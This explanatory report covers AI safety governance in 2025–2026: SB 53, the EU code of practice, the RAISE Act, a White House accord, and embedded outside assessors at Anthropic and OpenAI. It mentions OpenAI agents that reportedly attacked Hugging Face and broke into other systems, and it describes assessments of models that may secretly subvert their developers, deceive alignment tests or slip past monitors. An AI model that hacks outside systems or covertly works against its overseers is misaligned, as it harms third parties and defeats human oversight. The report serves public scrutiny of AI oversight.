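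SpaceX's purchase of xAI the following month gave SpaceX's board the formal power to overrule xAI's management. But Musk already ran xAI and was also SpaceX's chief executive, so a safety researcher who lost an argument with him could hardly appeal to the parent company, whereas someone at DeepMind who disagreed with Hassabis could at least appeal to Pichai.

The purchase could still lead to stronger safety review at xAI if SpaceX's directors took an interest. SpaceX is used to outside checks, since it needs a government licence to launch a rocket and must satisfy NASA before carrying the agency's astronauts. The directors could ask for a similar review before each new version of Grok, with engineers who don't work for xAI's product managers. But SpaceX also sells launches and satellite services to the US military, so an xAI researcher who objected to a military use of Grok would now be challenging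 an important customer of the parent company as well as its chief executive.

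## Laws, accords and outside assessors, 2025–2026

Nobody at xAI ranks above Musk, so a safety researcher who loses an argument with him has no one to appeal to, and any limit on his decisions has to come from outside the company. Since 2025, several American states, the European Union and the White House have written rules or agreements on how AI developers manage dangerous models. These mostly require a company to say who is responsible for safety and to keep its directors informed. None of them gives a safety team the power to stop a release, though some make it riskier for a company to ignore its own procedures.

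### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models. A year later he signed a milder one, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first law in the United States to regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable kind. The law's main duties apply to those developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

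These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets risk thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal use. It must also describe how the company is "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure it carries out the rest of the framework, but the law doesn't say what those practices must be. A company could satisfy the law by giving a committee of outsiders a veto or by leaving every decision to the chief executive, as long as it published the arrangement and followed it.

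In the earlier launch example, the safety team wanted ten more days to resolve conflicting tests. Launching on Monday without the team's consent would break state law if the company's framework requires that consent, but it would be legal if the framework lets the chief executive decide after hearing the team. SB 53 can turn an approval right that a company has chosen to grant into a legal duty, which is more than most of the safety teams in this history had. But it also gives company lawyers a reason to leave out the consent requirement, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is vaguer than its voluntary framework about who must do what.

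The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework. A company could violate this rule by announcing that its safety committee had reviewed a model when the committee had seen only a summary. Companies can still change their frameworks at any time, but they must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

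SB 53 does more for individual employees. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but they don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

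This is the closest the law comes to a reporting line to the board. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack could have used such a channel, and the directors should then have seen the warning. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), should have seen it too, because the state agreements entitle him to the same safety information as company directors. But a quarterly report would have been too slow for the alert of June 27, which came two weeks before the attack.

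SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to outside researchers, so an employee who discusses a dangerous model design with a specialist at a nonprofit can't rely on the law if the company objects. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in October was partly about such conversations.

California relied on older and broader laws when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 reported incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000.

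### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

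In the code's eighth commitment, companies promise to define clear responsibilities for these risks "across all levels of the organisation". The code divides the work into four roles that closely resemble the three lines model plus board oversight.

| Role | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or an independent council |
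| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking on them | An executive such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board or council whether the system is adequate | Internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The last column describes an arrangement that the code treats as sufficient, though a company may choose another that suits its structure. Under the suggested arrangement, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. OpenAI would have trouble presenting Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, as that executive. Anthropic would have a similar problem with Jared Kaplan, who has been both Responsible Scaling Officer and chief science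 officer. Either company could give the role to someone else or argue that a different arrangement works as well.

The code also requires the company's management bodies to oversee the resources that people in these roles receive, including staff, money, information and computing. OpenAI had no such duty when its Superalignment team couldn't get the chips it had been promised. But the code sets no percentage, and it gives team leaders no right to demand more if they think their allocation is too small. They could complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models.

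The code suggests judging how healthy a company's attitude to risk is by whether staff can challenge decisions and whether they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

Unlike SB 53, the code has a rule about stopping. A company that signs it promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. But the company makes that determination itself, and the code doesn't require the safety team's agreement. In the launch example, the chief executive could decide on Monday that two bad tests out of five were acceptable, and the team's objection would be part of the record.

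Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can therefore stop a model even when the company's own safety team has no power to do so. The team's written objection might be the best evidence that the company should have known better, which gives executives a reason to take it seriously.

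### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators first proposed requiring an annual outside audit of each large developer, but they removed this requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. The version they passed still prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the final text omits the prohibition.

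Under the earlier version of New York's law, a safety team could have told a chief executive that a launch against its advice might be illegal as well as unwise, though it would not have had a veto. Under the final law, it can make that argument only if the launch breaks the company's published framework. Like California, New York requires developers to explain how they use third parties for assessment, but it is stricter about reporting times and repeated offences. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and can face penalties of up to $3 million for later violations.

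Illinois's SB 315 takes up outside audits, which New York dropped. Such audits would help a safety team whose executives had quietly ignored the framework, because someone outside the company would find out. They would help less if the framework gave the team only an advisory role. Audits also usually happen after the event, so they may come too late to affect a launch dispute, which may last five days.

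### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord addresses internal authority more directly than the state laws do. Each company promised to have an internal team oversee its safety controls, to undergo outside assessments, and to have an independent board committee receive reports from the team and the assessors.

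The accord's promise of a board committee changes little at OpenAI, which already had one with stronger powers. It could change more at Meta and xAI, whose published frameworks gave the board no part in safety decisions. At Google, it could let the testers who moved to global affairs reach Alphabet's directors without going through the policy staff. But the accord doesn't require a company to let the committee delay a model.

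A company that ignored the accord would break a promise to the president but no law. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI showed the danger of this approach when it dismissed safety staff two days after the signing. Koch has worked inside an AI developer and now helps whistleblowers, so he has seen more of these disputes than most commentators, though mainly from the employees' side. The companies can answer that the accord took effect faster than a law could have, and that two of them soon let outsiders in.

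### METR's access at Anthropic

Outside testing of AI models was already common by then. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of unfinished models since GPT-4. These testers usually received a model and a deadline but knew little about how the company had trained the model or was using it internally. An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to its systems and staff, and can look for problems the company hasn't thought to mention.

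Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded assessors in his essay of September 12, 2026. On October 15 the company announced it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

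METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, but METR may describe what kind of material it removed and say whether it agrees with the removals. METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

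Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so its independence is better protected than a paid consultant's. But AI companies give it free access to their models, and it can't do the assessments if they stop cooperating.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report, came three weeks after the announcement and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It showed how much the rules on publication matter. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't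 discuss.

For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories in its October announcement. METR may have done the assessment under a separate agreement, or the subject may have required different rules. Either way, readers who expected the narrow October terms couldn't check the report's most important evidence.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. A detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help a less careful competitor, and METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Despite its gaps, the report had effects that a secret internal report with the same conclusions could not have had. NPR, the American public radio network, reported that it worried people in the field about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI, and that it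 prompted calls for regulation.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. But those inspectors represent an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can't give Anthropic orders, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. If METR's staff had learned of the dispute in the launch example, they could have argued for a delay and later told the public that Anthropic had refused.

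### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

On the day the essay appeared, Sam Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment and also used the phrase "employee-like access". According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors ten days later. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors published them. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, the day California filed its lawsuit.

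The company chose four organisations, whose tasks and terms differ.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Can't freely publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that its monitors missed | One training run, less than METR had proposed |
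| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how to correct it | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

A team of six at Apollo will spend four months testing four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers and that the models haven't tried to do so during internal use. Apollo gets access to selected models, saved versions from training, training data and records of flagged behaviour. Transluce has six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read those models' written reasoning and many transcripts of earlier training and tests.

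Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such checks are normal for anyone who will see a company's secrets, but OpenAI could also use its right of approval to keep out a critic. Transluce's published terms don't name anyone outside OpenAI who would review a rejection.

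OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce accepts redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Both assessors can tell readers how the redactions affect their findings. Almost everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public, so the value of these reports will depend on how often OpenAI asks for redactions.

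Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it on their word alone. If an engineer says that a manager switched off a monitor to save time, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal attestation or independent evidence, such as a log of the change. The rule prevents an assessor from publishing rumor as fact. But OpenAI controls the logs as well as the attestation, and an engineer who knows that the company will be asked to confirm the story may decide not to tell it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, and a refusal on an important point would look bad for OpenAI.

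**Disputes.** If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and the SSC, and can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. This is a stronger route of appeal than most of OpenAI's own safety staff are publicly known to have. However, the published terms cover disagreements about the assessment and don't specify whether an assessor who discovers an urgent danger should alert the committee immediately.

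Apollo will publish two reports and Transluce one. Transluce keeps editorial control but can't publish results about internal-only models, which keeps the public from learning about the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. The SSC will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings and has the authority to act on them. Its part-time directors have depended on the company's staff for briefings, so this will give them at least one technical report that executives can't edit.

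### Employee-level access or a first phase

Critics argue that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks this matters because employees "help you find your blind spots". Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, says he watched assessors bargain for small improvements in access during his last week. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

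Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for having the final say on much of what assessors may investigate and for setting different terms for each. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's comparison of the assessment with METR's own standards is fair. In October METR wrote that assessors should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

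In the earlier Hugging Face investigation, according to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave the three outside researchers two days on site and later extended this to six. That was too little time for the amount of material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Apollo's four months are a large improvement on six days, and Transluce's six weeks are a smaller one.

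OpenAI has presented the pilot as a beginning. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, where it mattered most for judging safety claims. A spokesperson said that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships. OpenAI also has good reason to be careful about who can reach its most capable models, because its agents have just broken into other organisations' systems.

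The critics are right that this is not employee-level access. Transluce, which negotiated the terms and has no obvious reason to criticize its own project, says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI may still sincerely intend this as a first phase, since a narrow pilot can lead to something better. thezvi is glad the pilot is happening with credible partners, but noticed that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by giving a date for full access.

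Anthropic's arrangement with outside assessors is more generous than OpenAI's, though not in every tier. In a lower tier, SecureBio needs permission to publish about Anthropic's models, whereas Apollo can publish about OpenAI's, subject to redactions. The difference is clearest in the top tier, where METR's staff can follow a problem from one part of Anthropic to another. At OpenAI, METR must stay within one training run unless both sides agree to a wider scope.

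None of OpenAI's four assessments is designed to check whether the company follows its own safety rules, which thezvi regards as an embedded assessor's main job. An assessor could ask when the Safety Advisory Group received a test result, what it recommended and whether the chief executive waited for the advice. Answering those questions doesn't require a better theory of how AI models think, and the answers would probably reveal few secrets useful to competitors. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It is supposed to include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.
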